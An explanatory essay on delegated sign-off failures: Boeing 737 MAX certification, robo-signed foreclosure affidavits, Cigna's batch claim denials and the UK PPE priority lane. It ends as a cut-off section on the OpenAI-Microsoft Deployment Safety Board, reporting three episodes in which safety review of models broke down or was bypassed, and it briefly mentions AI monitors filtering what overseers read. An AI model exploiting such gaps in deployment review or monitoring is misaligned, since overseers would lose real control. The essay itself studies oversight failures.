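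The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, in which the pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. The guidance allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting those numbers. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. Boeing's revised hazard assessment in 2016 concluded that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, because the pilot could not regain control.

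Boeing did not submit that assessment to the FAA. It also withheld an earlier analysis that rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing considered this an internal document that certification did not require, so the FAA did not have to review it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the required safety assessments as MCAS changed. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the formal risk assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, the last months before certification. FAA managers said this timing wasn't unusual.

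News of the change did reach the FAA, but it went to the wrong people.

| FAA staff | Their part in the certification | Did they know that MCAS had become more powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Flew the aircraft in the final months | Yes |
| Engineer reviewing the system safety assessment | Recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing | No |
| Official responsible for the pilots' manual | Agreed to remove MCAS from it | No |

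Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked for the removal. The FAA board that set training requirements therefore never fully understood what MCAS did and could not judge whether pilots needed training on it.

### How an approval outlives the design

Each of these FAA employees made a reasonable decision for the version of MCAS they knew about. When Boeing changed the software, nobody withdrew the earlier decisions, and nothing in the process required anyone to. Those decisions remained in effect, and the final certificate relied on them.

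To reopen such an approval, somebody has to know both that the design has changed and that the approval depended on the old version. The test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, but they probably didn't know what the engineer had assumed when he recommended delegation. The engineer knew his own assumptions but had no reason to look again, because the work now belonged to Boeing. People at Boeing knew enough to connect the two but had a commercial reason not to. If nobody reopens the approval, the reviewer will miss every flaw that the change introduces, however carefully he read the original description. Something similar had happened at NASA, where problem reports kept listing a backup seal that managers no longer counted on.

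The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "feedback paths" to the certification process, which often takes five years, so that people would reassess safety when the design changed. It found a related problem in the Changed Product Rule, the regulation for new versions of old aircraft. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. For each later version, the rule requires a new assessment of the parts that are changed or affected by the changes, and the rest keeps its old approval. The panel concluded that the FAA had followed the rule for the MAX and that the rule works well for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effect or for how systems and pilots interact. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the newer regulation on equipment for pilots, and nobody designed tests of how a crew would cope with it.

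The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that a fully informed FAA would have caught the flaw. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations did not cover. If the FAA's technical staff had understood this, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on the issue, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to pull the nose up. This judgement relies on hindsight, but it is specific and seems plausible. The fire-prone batteries of another Boeing aircraft, the 787, are a reason for more caution. American accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

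### A certification that complied with the rules

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published by the DOT Office of Inspector General in February 2021, concludes that both had followed the established process but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. Several FAA certification engineers said they did not have a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

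*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), produced by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reached a harsher conclusion. It blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff argued that the rules needed repair if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in five months. The committee's Republican leaders also stressed that the FAA had followed its process, but they accepted that the FAA and Boeing had to re-examine the assumptions behind it. Their statement, on the inspector general's timeline, is reproduced in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The two parties were closer on the facts than their language suggests.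 Compliance with procedure is the least a signature can confirm, and it was a poor defence of the decision to certify the MAX.

The Transportation Department's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, blamed a lack of effective communication and noted that certification relies on "complete, candid information from manufacturers". The complaint about Boeing is fair, but it also amounts to an admission that the FAA's check was weakest where Boeing had the most to gain from saying little. Nor does Boeing's silence explain why the FAA's own test pilots and engineers failed to share what they knew with each other, which the inspector general also criticised.

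Boeing's ODA unit could have kept the FAA informed, since its members worked inside the company and represented the agency. The House committee found that members who raised critical MAX issues within Boeing had not kept the FAA adequately informed. In a survey during the MAX certification, many members told the inspector general that they felt undue pressure from managers. Earlier FAA investigations had also found people in the unit representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the unit's two most senior people "will not advocate" for the company. In a draft survey report from February 2020, 54% of staff in the FAA's certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

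The best argument for delegation is its safety record. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and in the US only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. The review, which cited these figures, held that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided that the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The record is good evidence that the system handles familiar designs well. It is much weaker evidence of how the system handles a new function that the manufacturer has reason to play down, because such cases are rare and accidents are rarer still. The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and FAA staff, so it does not show how much the manufacturers' own reviewers contributed.

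### The 2020 law and delegation today

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. HSToday reports that this time the agency made the compliance findings for the design changes itself. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the outdated description by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act also gave the FAA the power to approve the members of ODA units.

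The Act also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify aircraft without a modern system for alerting the crew. Two more versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, missed the deadline. Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the fleet. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It certified the MAX 10 in October, which triggered the new safety requirements for the rest of the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

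Other reforms have moved more slowly. An expert panel required by the Act made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). It had accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021, but two were still open in mid-2026. One was to revise the Changed Product Rule. The other was, among other things, to require the FAA group responsible for pilot training to formally document its approvals.

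The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years from 1 June. The main dispute has been about airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production. That October, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) criticised the agency for having no criteria for returning delegated authority.

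The FAA then compared Boeing's certification with its own. From 29 September 2025, the two issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. By then, the production limit for the MAX had risen from 38 to 47 a month, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

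Few organisations compare delegated review with their own, so the trial deserves some credit. But similar findings could mean that both sets of inspectors catch the defects or that both miss the same ones. Boeing also knew who was inspecting each week. And the trial tested only the final checks on finished aircraft, not design approval. A MAX with the original MCAS, built to the FAA-certified design, could have passed in either week.

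## Bulk sign-off of foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials

Someone who signs routine paperwork in bulk may have less than a minute per file. American mortgage companies before 2010 and the health insurer Cigna both needed a person to take responsibility for each document, and both kept having people sign after there were too many files to review.

### What Jeffrey Stephan swore to

When a borrower stops paying a mortgage, the lender can foreclose, which means taking and selling the home. The servicer, the company that collects the payments, usually handles this. In about half of US states the servicer has to go to court, where judges routinely decide uncontested cases without a trial. They rely on an affidavit, a sworn written statement from one of the servicer's employees, instead of a live witness.

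Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned him about the one he had signed in her case. In it, Stephan had sworn that he had the records of her mortgage under his "custody and control" and that a true copy of her loan note was attached. His answers, in the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), describe how an affidavit normally reached him:

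1. An outside law firm wrote it, including the amounts owed, and uploaded it.
2. Stephan's team of 14 printed it, filled in the blanks and stamped his name on it.
3. Stephan compared the main amounts with GMAC's computer system and signed.
4. A notary certified his signature without having seen him sign.
5. The team sent it back to the law firm.

Stephan did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits were attached. He did not know whether anything in the affidavit was true apart from the borrower's name, his own authority to sign, the amounts and the due date. He knew that judges relied on the affidavit. He also did not know how GMAC entered payments into its system or kept the data accurate, so his comparison could catch an amount that the lawyers had copied wrongly, but not a payment that GMAC had recorded wrongly.

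Six months earlier, in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) for a Florida case, Stephan had agreed that he assumed his team had checked the documents. But he also testified that the team did not verify the information, because it relied on the lawyers. The lawyers got the name of the company entitled to foreclose from another unit at GMAC.

### About a minute per document

In the Florida case, Stephan estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. By June 2010 his estimate had fallen to between 6,000 and 8,000, or about 400 a day. Other servicers worked at similar speeds. At Wells Fargo, some employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). (HUD is the federal housing department, which insures many mortgages.) In an eight-hour day with no breaks and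 no other work, a person could spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each of 400 documents, or 48 seconds on each of 600.

| Who | Documents | Longest average time |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan, 2009 estimate | 10,000 a month (21 working days) | 60 seconds |
| Stephan, 2010 estimate | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Busiest Wells Fargo signers | 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| Busiest Wells Fargo notaries | 1,000 a day | 29 seconds |

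Stephan testified that he checked the amounts on every affidavit for a judgment without trial, and that each took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, a day's 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. His claim is barely possible, because the 400 included deeds and mortgage transfers, which he may have signed faster. But 96 affidavits at five minutes each would fill an eight-hour day, leaving no time for the other 304 documents. The HUD Office of Inspector General's report on his employer, *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), overstates his testimony by giving his figures as 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month.

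Average time per file is a crude test of whether a signer reviewed the files, but an outsider can apply it without opening any of them. If the longest possible average is far below what the task needs, most files weren't properly reviewed. A high average proves much less, since a signer can leave a file open and do something else. An average can also obscure a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones. The test also requires an estimate of how long a proper review takes, which depends on the work. Comparing four amounts on a screen might take a minute, but reading a loan file would take longer.

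A manager at Wells Fargo told the inspectors that she had started a two-week study to show how many people the work needed. She and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it. After a few days, the backlog was so large that senior management noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. This is her own account, but it fits a March 2008 email that the inspectors quote. The email told signers that documents would arrive by 9 a.m. and had to be signed by noon, and that they should set aside 30 minutes a day for this. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

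### Were the foreclosures wrong?

The practice became known as "robo-signing", which the inspector general defined as signing documents automatically without verifying the facts. GMAC, by then renamed Ally, suspended evictions in the affected states in September 2010. A spokesperson told HousingWire that an internal review of the affidavits had found no misstatements about how much borrowers owed, whether they were behind on payments or who owned the loan.

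The Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators then examined 14 servicers, which together handled more than two-thirds of the market, and reviewed about 2,800 of their foreclosure files. Their findings, published in April 2011, were mostly consistent with Ally's defence of the outcomes. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Errors in the affidavit amounts were typically under $500, and nearly half of them disadvantaged the borrower.

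The regulators were much harsher about the process, finding that signers often had not checked what they swore to, most servicers had too few staff, and internal audits had missed the basic problems. Some servicers assumed that the investors who owned the loans were supervising the law firms, and checked only that a firm was on the investors' approved list.

When nearly every borrower is in default, signing without reading gives the right result nearly every time, which probably helps to explain why the practice lasted. It harms the few borrowers whose homes should not be foreclosed on. Regulators found a small number of these cases, including borrowers who had legal protection as members of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had qualified for a trial period of lower payments. The amounts owed can be correct in all of these cases, so a signer who checks only the amounts would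 miss them. Stephan testified that he did not know whether his affidavits mentioned changes to a loan's terms.

Nobody knows how many such cases there were, so the chain's miss rate is unknown. The regulators said they had examined too few files to give a reliable estimate. They also had not reviewed full payment histories, so they may have missed payments that servicers had recorded wrongly. They ordered each servicer to hire an independent firm to find the borrowers who had been harmed financially. But the Federal Reserve later reported that, from January 2013, 15 companies agreed to provide about $3.9 billion in payments to borrowers and $6.1 billion in other help in return for ending these reviews early. Borrowers got money sooner than they might have if the reviews had continued.

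### The Maine ruling and the 2012 settlement

The Maine court held that the affidavit in the Bradbury case had been made in bad faith. It ordered the lender, Fannie Mae, to pay the legal costs of exposing the affidavit and dismissed the foreclosure case, though Fannie Mae could file again. The court declined to hold GMAC in contempt, even though a GMAC employee had signed the affidavit. Maine's highest court upheld the decision (Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*).

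In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally and Wells Fargo, settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) divides the total into $20 billion in relief for borrowers, such as smaller debts and cheaper loans, and $5 billion in cash. The total is a poor measure of what robo-signing cost because the settlement also covered other misconduct, such as deceiving borrowers who asked for easier terms.

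The court orders that put the settlement into effect require signers to review reliable evidence of the default and have personal knowledge of what they swear to, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). The old affidavits had already claimed personal knowledge, so the settlement's more useful additions were compulsory training, an independent monitor and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Wells Fargo had started training its signers in October 2010, but HUD's inspectors still worried that they were now checking figures against a summary screen instead of the underlying records.

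### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Health insurers refuse to pay some claims because they consider the treatment medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer has to review the claim first. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to reject claims without opening the patient's file.

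Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would cover certain tests and procedures. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged those that did not match. The flagged claims went to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds.

According to company documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An internal spreadsheet had a column headed "PxDx" with the number of cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna timed the cases, so the 1.2-second average is harder to assess than the number of denials.

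One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February, too many to have reviewed properly. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would have taken about 40 hours in total.

One claim Dopke denied was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

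A doctor who signs every denial the software proposes catches none of the wrong ones. That leaves the appeal as the only real check, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If wrongly denied patients also appealed at that rate, 95% of wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said reviews took place after treatment, so the system decided only whether Cigna would pay and did not deny anyone care. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but repeatedly declined to give details.

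The point about care is fair, although the patient still gets the bill. The point about approvals is less convincing because it leaves out the claims that didn't match. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and said checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

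Muney's argument about cost also shows that the slower process had protected patients from denials of small claims. A denial with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was cheaper. PxDx made denials almost free. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test even though its staff expected "a negative customer experience".

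### A false oath and a missing judgement

Stephan falsely swore that he had personal knowledge of facts he hadn't checked. The affidavit was improper even if the borrower owed the full amount. Most of those facts were in the servicer's own records, so good software could have done much of the checking better than a tired employee, though the affidavit would have had to state accurately who or what had done it.

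Whereas a foreclosure affidavit is a witness's statement, the complaint about Cigna's denials is that the law called for a doctor's medical judgement and the software had in effect already made it, using a list that could not take account of the patient's history. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, under which they are supposed to be objective and flexible in each case. Better software would not fix this, because the law requires a doctor to decide. Some Cigna executives had thought the system might be in a legal grey zone, but a former official said the company's lawyers approved it.

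No court has yet settled the question. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) names six of them, who seek benefits under the federal law on employee benefit plans. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let the lawsuit continue but dismissed, with permission to amend, the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied the six their benefits (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025)). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients are at a disadvantage on this point because a denial letter may not show which process produced it.

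The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to question its witnesses only once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)).

### Laws that require a human decision

State legislators have meanwhile turned their attention to AI-based claims software. NFP, an insurance broker, cites a US Senate committee report which found that such software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

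California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from leaving medical-necessity denials to an algorithm. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make the decision and consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx was used. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 addresses delegated sign-off more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

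Little public evidence so far shows that these laws have changed how doctors review claims. Neither sets a minimum time per case, and state insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. PxDx operated for more than a decade while many states already required a doctor's review, so another duty to review may not achieve much unless somebody checks how doctors carry it out. The same problem arises when AI monitors choose what staff at AI companies read. Insurers, at least, may already have the data for such a check. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, and a regulator could ask to see it.

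## The UK's priority lane for pandemic equipment contracts

In the spring of 2020, the British officials who bought protective equipment for hospitals had far more offers than they could assess. They moved some to the front of the queue, mostly offers that ministers, members of parliament (MPs) or senior officials had forwarded. Officials first called this fast track the VIP lane and later the High Priority Lane. The health department spent £4.2 billion through it, about half of its total spending on protective equipment. In 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful.

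### A flood of offers

Hospitals and care homes needed more masks, gowns and gloves than the national stockpile could supply, and governments around the world were trying to buy the same goods. An open competition for a public contract normally takes at least 40 days, but in an extreme emergency the rules let a government choose a supplier without one. The health department did this for all of its roughly 400 equipment contracts.

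*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the government chose suppliers. Its author, Heather Hallett, chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. On 23 March 2020, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for offers unless it had a proper system for sorting them. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, made the appeal anyway on 10 April. In about 15 weeks, 15,000 suppliers sent some 25,000 offers. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, another 2,400 were waiting, and three were about to become contracts.

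Well-connected suppliers often skipped the online form and sent their offers to ministers or MPs, whose offices forwarded the offers and kept asking about their progress. Answering these questions slowed the buyers down further. In March, Emily Lawson of NHS England decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox, where a dedicated team would handle them and keep the referrers informed.

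The mailbox ended up holding both promising offers and offers from people who were hard to ignore. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, carried out the first official investigation. It found no written rules for what went into the mailbox (*Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020).

### From referral to signature

An offer had to pass through eight steps, each with its own team. The table shows the main ones.

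| Stage | Ordinary offer | Priority-lane offer | Weakness in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Supplier filled in an online form | Referrer's email went to the mailbox | No written rules for the mailbox |
| First screening | A general team worked through the backlog | A caseworker applied looser criteria and aimed to reply within 24 hours | Referrers and suppliers pressed caseworkers |
| Technical check | Comparison with the required specifications | Same check, with attention from a specialist team | Officials generally could not check quality until the goods reached the UK |
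| Due diligence | Check on the supplier's finances and reliability | Same check | At first, one or two people did about 20 checks a day on UK companies |
| Closing | Negotiation of the contract | Same process | Most due diligence happened only here |
| Accounting officer | Approval of the spending | Same approval | Three people covered all the contracts |

The priority lane mainly changed which offers reached the reviewers and how soon, whereas the fast track in the earlier calculation skipped two of three reviews. The lane was still a large advantage, because prices and stocks changed so quickly that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks. An ordinary offer could fail because it waited too long for review.

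Some checks didn't yet exist when the department signed its first contracts. According to Med-Tech News, the auditors found that 71 suppliers had won contracts worth £1.5 billion before officials standardised the process. The National Crime Agency began comparing suppliers with its fraud intelligence only in May, too late for contracts signed in April. It eventually checked 6,269 companies and flagged 40 as higher risk. These gaps affected both lanes, but they probably affected the priority lane more because its offers moved faster.

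The accounting officers, the senior officials responsible for the department's spending, made the final decision. Two of them handled offers below £100 million, and the third handled larger ones. They dealt with an average of four offers a day, and sometimes eleven, each with up to a dozen documents. They could compare a price with recent prices, though Hallett found that the price data often didn't match the equipment. For everything else they relied on what the teams below them had put in the file, so their approval was largely delegated sign-off. Government guidance required a clear record of why officials had bypassed the normal routes, but the auditors often couldn't find one, as the Institute for Government's *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts* pointed out.

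### One in ten against one in a hundred

The auditors' best-known finding was that about one in ten companies in the priority lane won a contract, compared with about one in a hundred in the ordinary lane (The London Economic). Civil Service World's *PPE suppliers referred by ministers and civil servants marked 'high priority'* reports that the priority lane's success rate was 14 times the ordinary lane's. In Hallett's later data, 54 of 430 priority suppliers (12.6%) and 160 of 15,194 others (1.1%) won contracts, which makes the priority rate about 12 times the other.

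These rates don't prove that the priority lane had lower standards, because the two groups of suppliers were different. Anyone could fill in the online form. When the government appealed for ventilators that March, officials thought only 40 of the first 700 or so offers were worth following up. Suppose half of the credible equipment suppliers in each lane won a contract. The actual success rates would then follow if 25% of the referred suppliers and 2% of the others were credible. Several officials who worked on the purchases said that the referred offers were better.

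The contracts' results are a better test. If reviewers applied the same standards to a better set of offers, the priority contracts should have turned out at least as well as the rest.

| | Priority lane | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Total value | £4.2 billion | about £4.4 billion |
| Signed directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Confirmed quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

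The government also paid higher average prices for each type of equipment bought through the priority lane. Dealing with middlemen tends to raise prices and makes it harder for the buyer to know what is being made.

This comparison makes the lane look somewhat worse than it was. Its contracts were about twice as large on average, so each had more that could go wrong, and the department probably signed more of them early, when the market was at its worst. For every £1 billion spent, 5.0 contracts in the priority lane had quality problems, compared with 4.3 outside it, a small difference. The price data also aren't adjusted for differences in specification and date. So the figures don't show that the referred offers were much worse. But officials had put those offers first because they expected them to be better, and there is little evidence that they were.

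Priority suppliers also had a named caseworker, quicker replies and feedback they could use to improve an incomplete offer. Two identical offers could therefore have different chances of winning a contract, even if every later reviewer treated them the same way.

### The High Court ruling

Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts in court. *Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State* (O'Farrell, 2022) lists six with PestFix, two with Clandeboye and one with Ayanda, which was to supply 200 million masks for £252.5 million. According to The Herald, the government's barrister argued that the lane had produced many credible offers in a market where deals often failed within "minutes". The government also argued that only the accounting officers could award a contract, and that they did not consider how an offer had arrived.

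Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled on 12 January 2022 that the lane had breached the duty to treat suppliers equally. Local Government Lawyer's *Use of VIP lanes in government PPE procurement unlawful, High Court finds* (2022) quotes her reasons at length. She found that the size of the company, the type of equipment and the quantity on offer were good reasons to look at an offer early, but an email from a senior referrer was not. Reaching the technical check sooner improved a supplier's chances, even if nobody at that check cared who had sent the offer.

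The government won on most other points. The judge found that PestFix and Ayanda had deserved priority on the merits of their offers and would very likely have won their contracts anyway, so she refused to issue a formal declaration. (Clandeboye had never been in the lane.) She also held that the financial and technical checks on PestFix and Ayanda were sufficient.

The health department cited that last finding in its defence, but the court was judging whether the decisions were rational in the circumstances, and a check can pass that test and still miss a lot of bad equipment. Halliday and Sammour (2022), two of the claimants' barristers, note that the judge found the decisions rational even for equipment that didn't match the NHS's requirements. She also excluded evidence of how much the government had spent on unfit equipment as irrelevant to the legal claims.

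### Unusable equipment and PPE Medpro

The health department later classified 3.86 billion items as unfit to send out and identified £2.6 billion of public money as "at risk". Hallett reports that the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused protective equipment in total, but this figure is a poor measure of the reviewers' work because it includes usable equipment that nobody needed. Officials set high buying targets because they did not know how much hospitals already had, and even perfect technical checks would not have prevented the resulting surplus.

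In October 2025, the High Court ordered PPE Medpro, a company that had come through the priority lane, to repay about £122 million because it could not show that the 25 million surgical gowns it supplied had gone through a validated sterilisation process. The case was about whether the company had breached its contract, so it is only indirect evidence of how well officials had checked the offer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has written a chapter on PPE Medpro but cannot publish it yet, to protect criminal investigations (*Module 5 'In Brief' summary*, 2026).

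### Did the emergency require the lane?

The shortage was real, and Hallett accepts that officials had to buy without competition and prioritise some offers. She found no evidence of corruption in the final contract decisions. But she objects to prioritising offers because of who referred them, and concludes that nobody should set up such a lane again.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought equipment in the same world market without a priority lane. Northern Ireland's buyers sorted every offer the same way, whoever had sent it, and did not report difficulty with the volume. Their experience makes the lane look less inevitable, but they were buying for fewer than two million people, so it doesn't prove that England could have done the same.

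The lane also used up scarce staff. At the peak, 38 of the roughly 508 officials buying protective equipment worked on it, serving about 3% of the suppliers. These 38 tended to be more experienced than their colleagues. According to an internal update in April 2020, "VIP escalation is obstructing progress of more viable opportunities" with larger manufacturers. If that was right, a lane meant to speed up the supply of equipment was delaying some of it.

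### What a referral tells a junior screener

A caseworker with hundreds of offers and little information about any of them will naturally take a minister's interest as a good sign. How good a sign it is depends on whether the minister's office checked the offer before forwarding it, which the caseworker may not be able to tell from the email. Suppose that 5% of offers are sound. If the office forwards everything it receives, a referred offer still has a 5% chance of being sound. If the office checks first, and is five times as likely to forward a sound offer as a bad one, the chance rises to 21%.

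Most of the referrals seem to have been closer to the first kind. Of the 33 referrers who gave Hallett relevant evidence, nearly two-thirds had not checked the supplier. Some thought checking was somebody else's job. David Meller, who owned a fashion company, was a friend of the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove and had donated to Gove's party leadership campaign. Gove asked his staff to make sure officials considered Meller's offers, but did no checks, since those were the procurement officials' job. The officials wrote in their documents that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear". Meller's company won seven contracts worth about £164 million.

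The officials were treating Gove's interest as information about the supplier, while Gove was relying on them to find that information. None of this shows that Meller's offers were bad. Chris Hall, one of the managers, testified that he made a similar inference when Lord Feldman, a former Conservative Party chairman who was helping to find equipment, mentioned a supplier's links to the party. Hall took this to mean that Feldman had some confidence in the supplier.

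A referral also made it harder to reject an offer. More than half of the referrers asked for updates, and suppliers often threatened to complain to ministers or the press. A caseworker who rejected an offer might have to defend the rejection to a minister's office, but could instead pass the offer on and let the technical team decide. Even caseworkers who thought a referral was no evidence of an offer's quality therefore had a reason to pass it on.

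Senior reviewers may not notice any of this. David Williams, the accounting officer for the largest contracts, told the inquiry that a referrer's identity had not affected his approvals. That may well be true, but the referrers had already influenced which offers reached him.

A referral did not guarantee a contract. Gove also forwarded about 20 suppliers from the Labour MP Rachel Reeves and asked officials to look at them "closely", but the officials rejected them all. The technical team also resisted some of the pressure. In April 2020 Max Cairnduff, who ran the priority lane, suggested giving VIP offers some extra weight when two offers were otherwise equal, and the team refused. Cairnduff later told the inquiry that his suggestion was wrong and that he had made it when he was "buried in an ocean of cases".

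For the next emergency, Hallett wants every supplier to get the same standard reply, apply through one portal and not contact the officials assessing the offers. This would remove much of the pressure on junior staff, but it could also lose useful information, since a referrer sometimes knows that a factory exists and has masks in stock. The portal could have a field for that information and the factory's address, so that an official can check it without knowing who sent it.

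## The Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft

Officials in the British priority lane often took a minister's referral as a sign that somebody had checked the supplier. OpenAI's directors similarly depended largely on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them whether new AI models had passed safety reviews.

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft, was responsible for those reviews. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine. The joint board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss Altman.

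Former insiders and journalists have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when the review broke down or nearly did.

| Episode | Who depended on whose word | What exposed the gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of GPT-4, late 2022 | The directors on Altman's | A director asked for the documents | Press accounts |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The joint board on Microsoft's, the directors on Altman's | An employee mentioned it to a director | Press accounts, sworn testimony, Microsoft's own confirmation |
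| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The chief technology officer on Altman's | She asked OpenAI's top lawyer | Sworn testimony, press accounts |

The sworn testimony comes from a trial in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. No court has made findings about any of the three episodes.

### What the joint board reviewed

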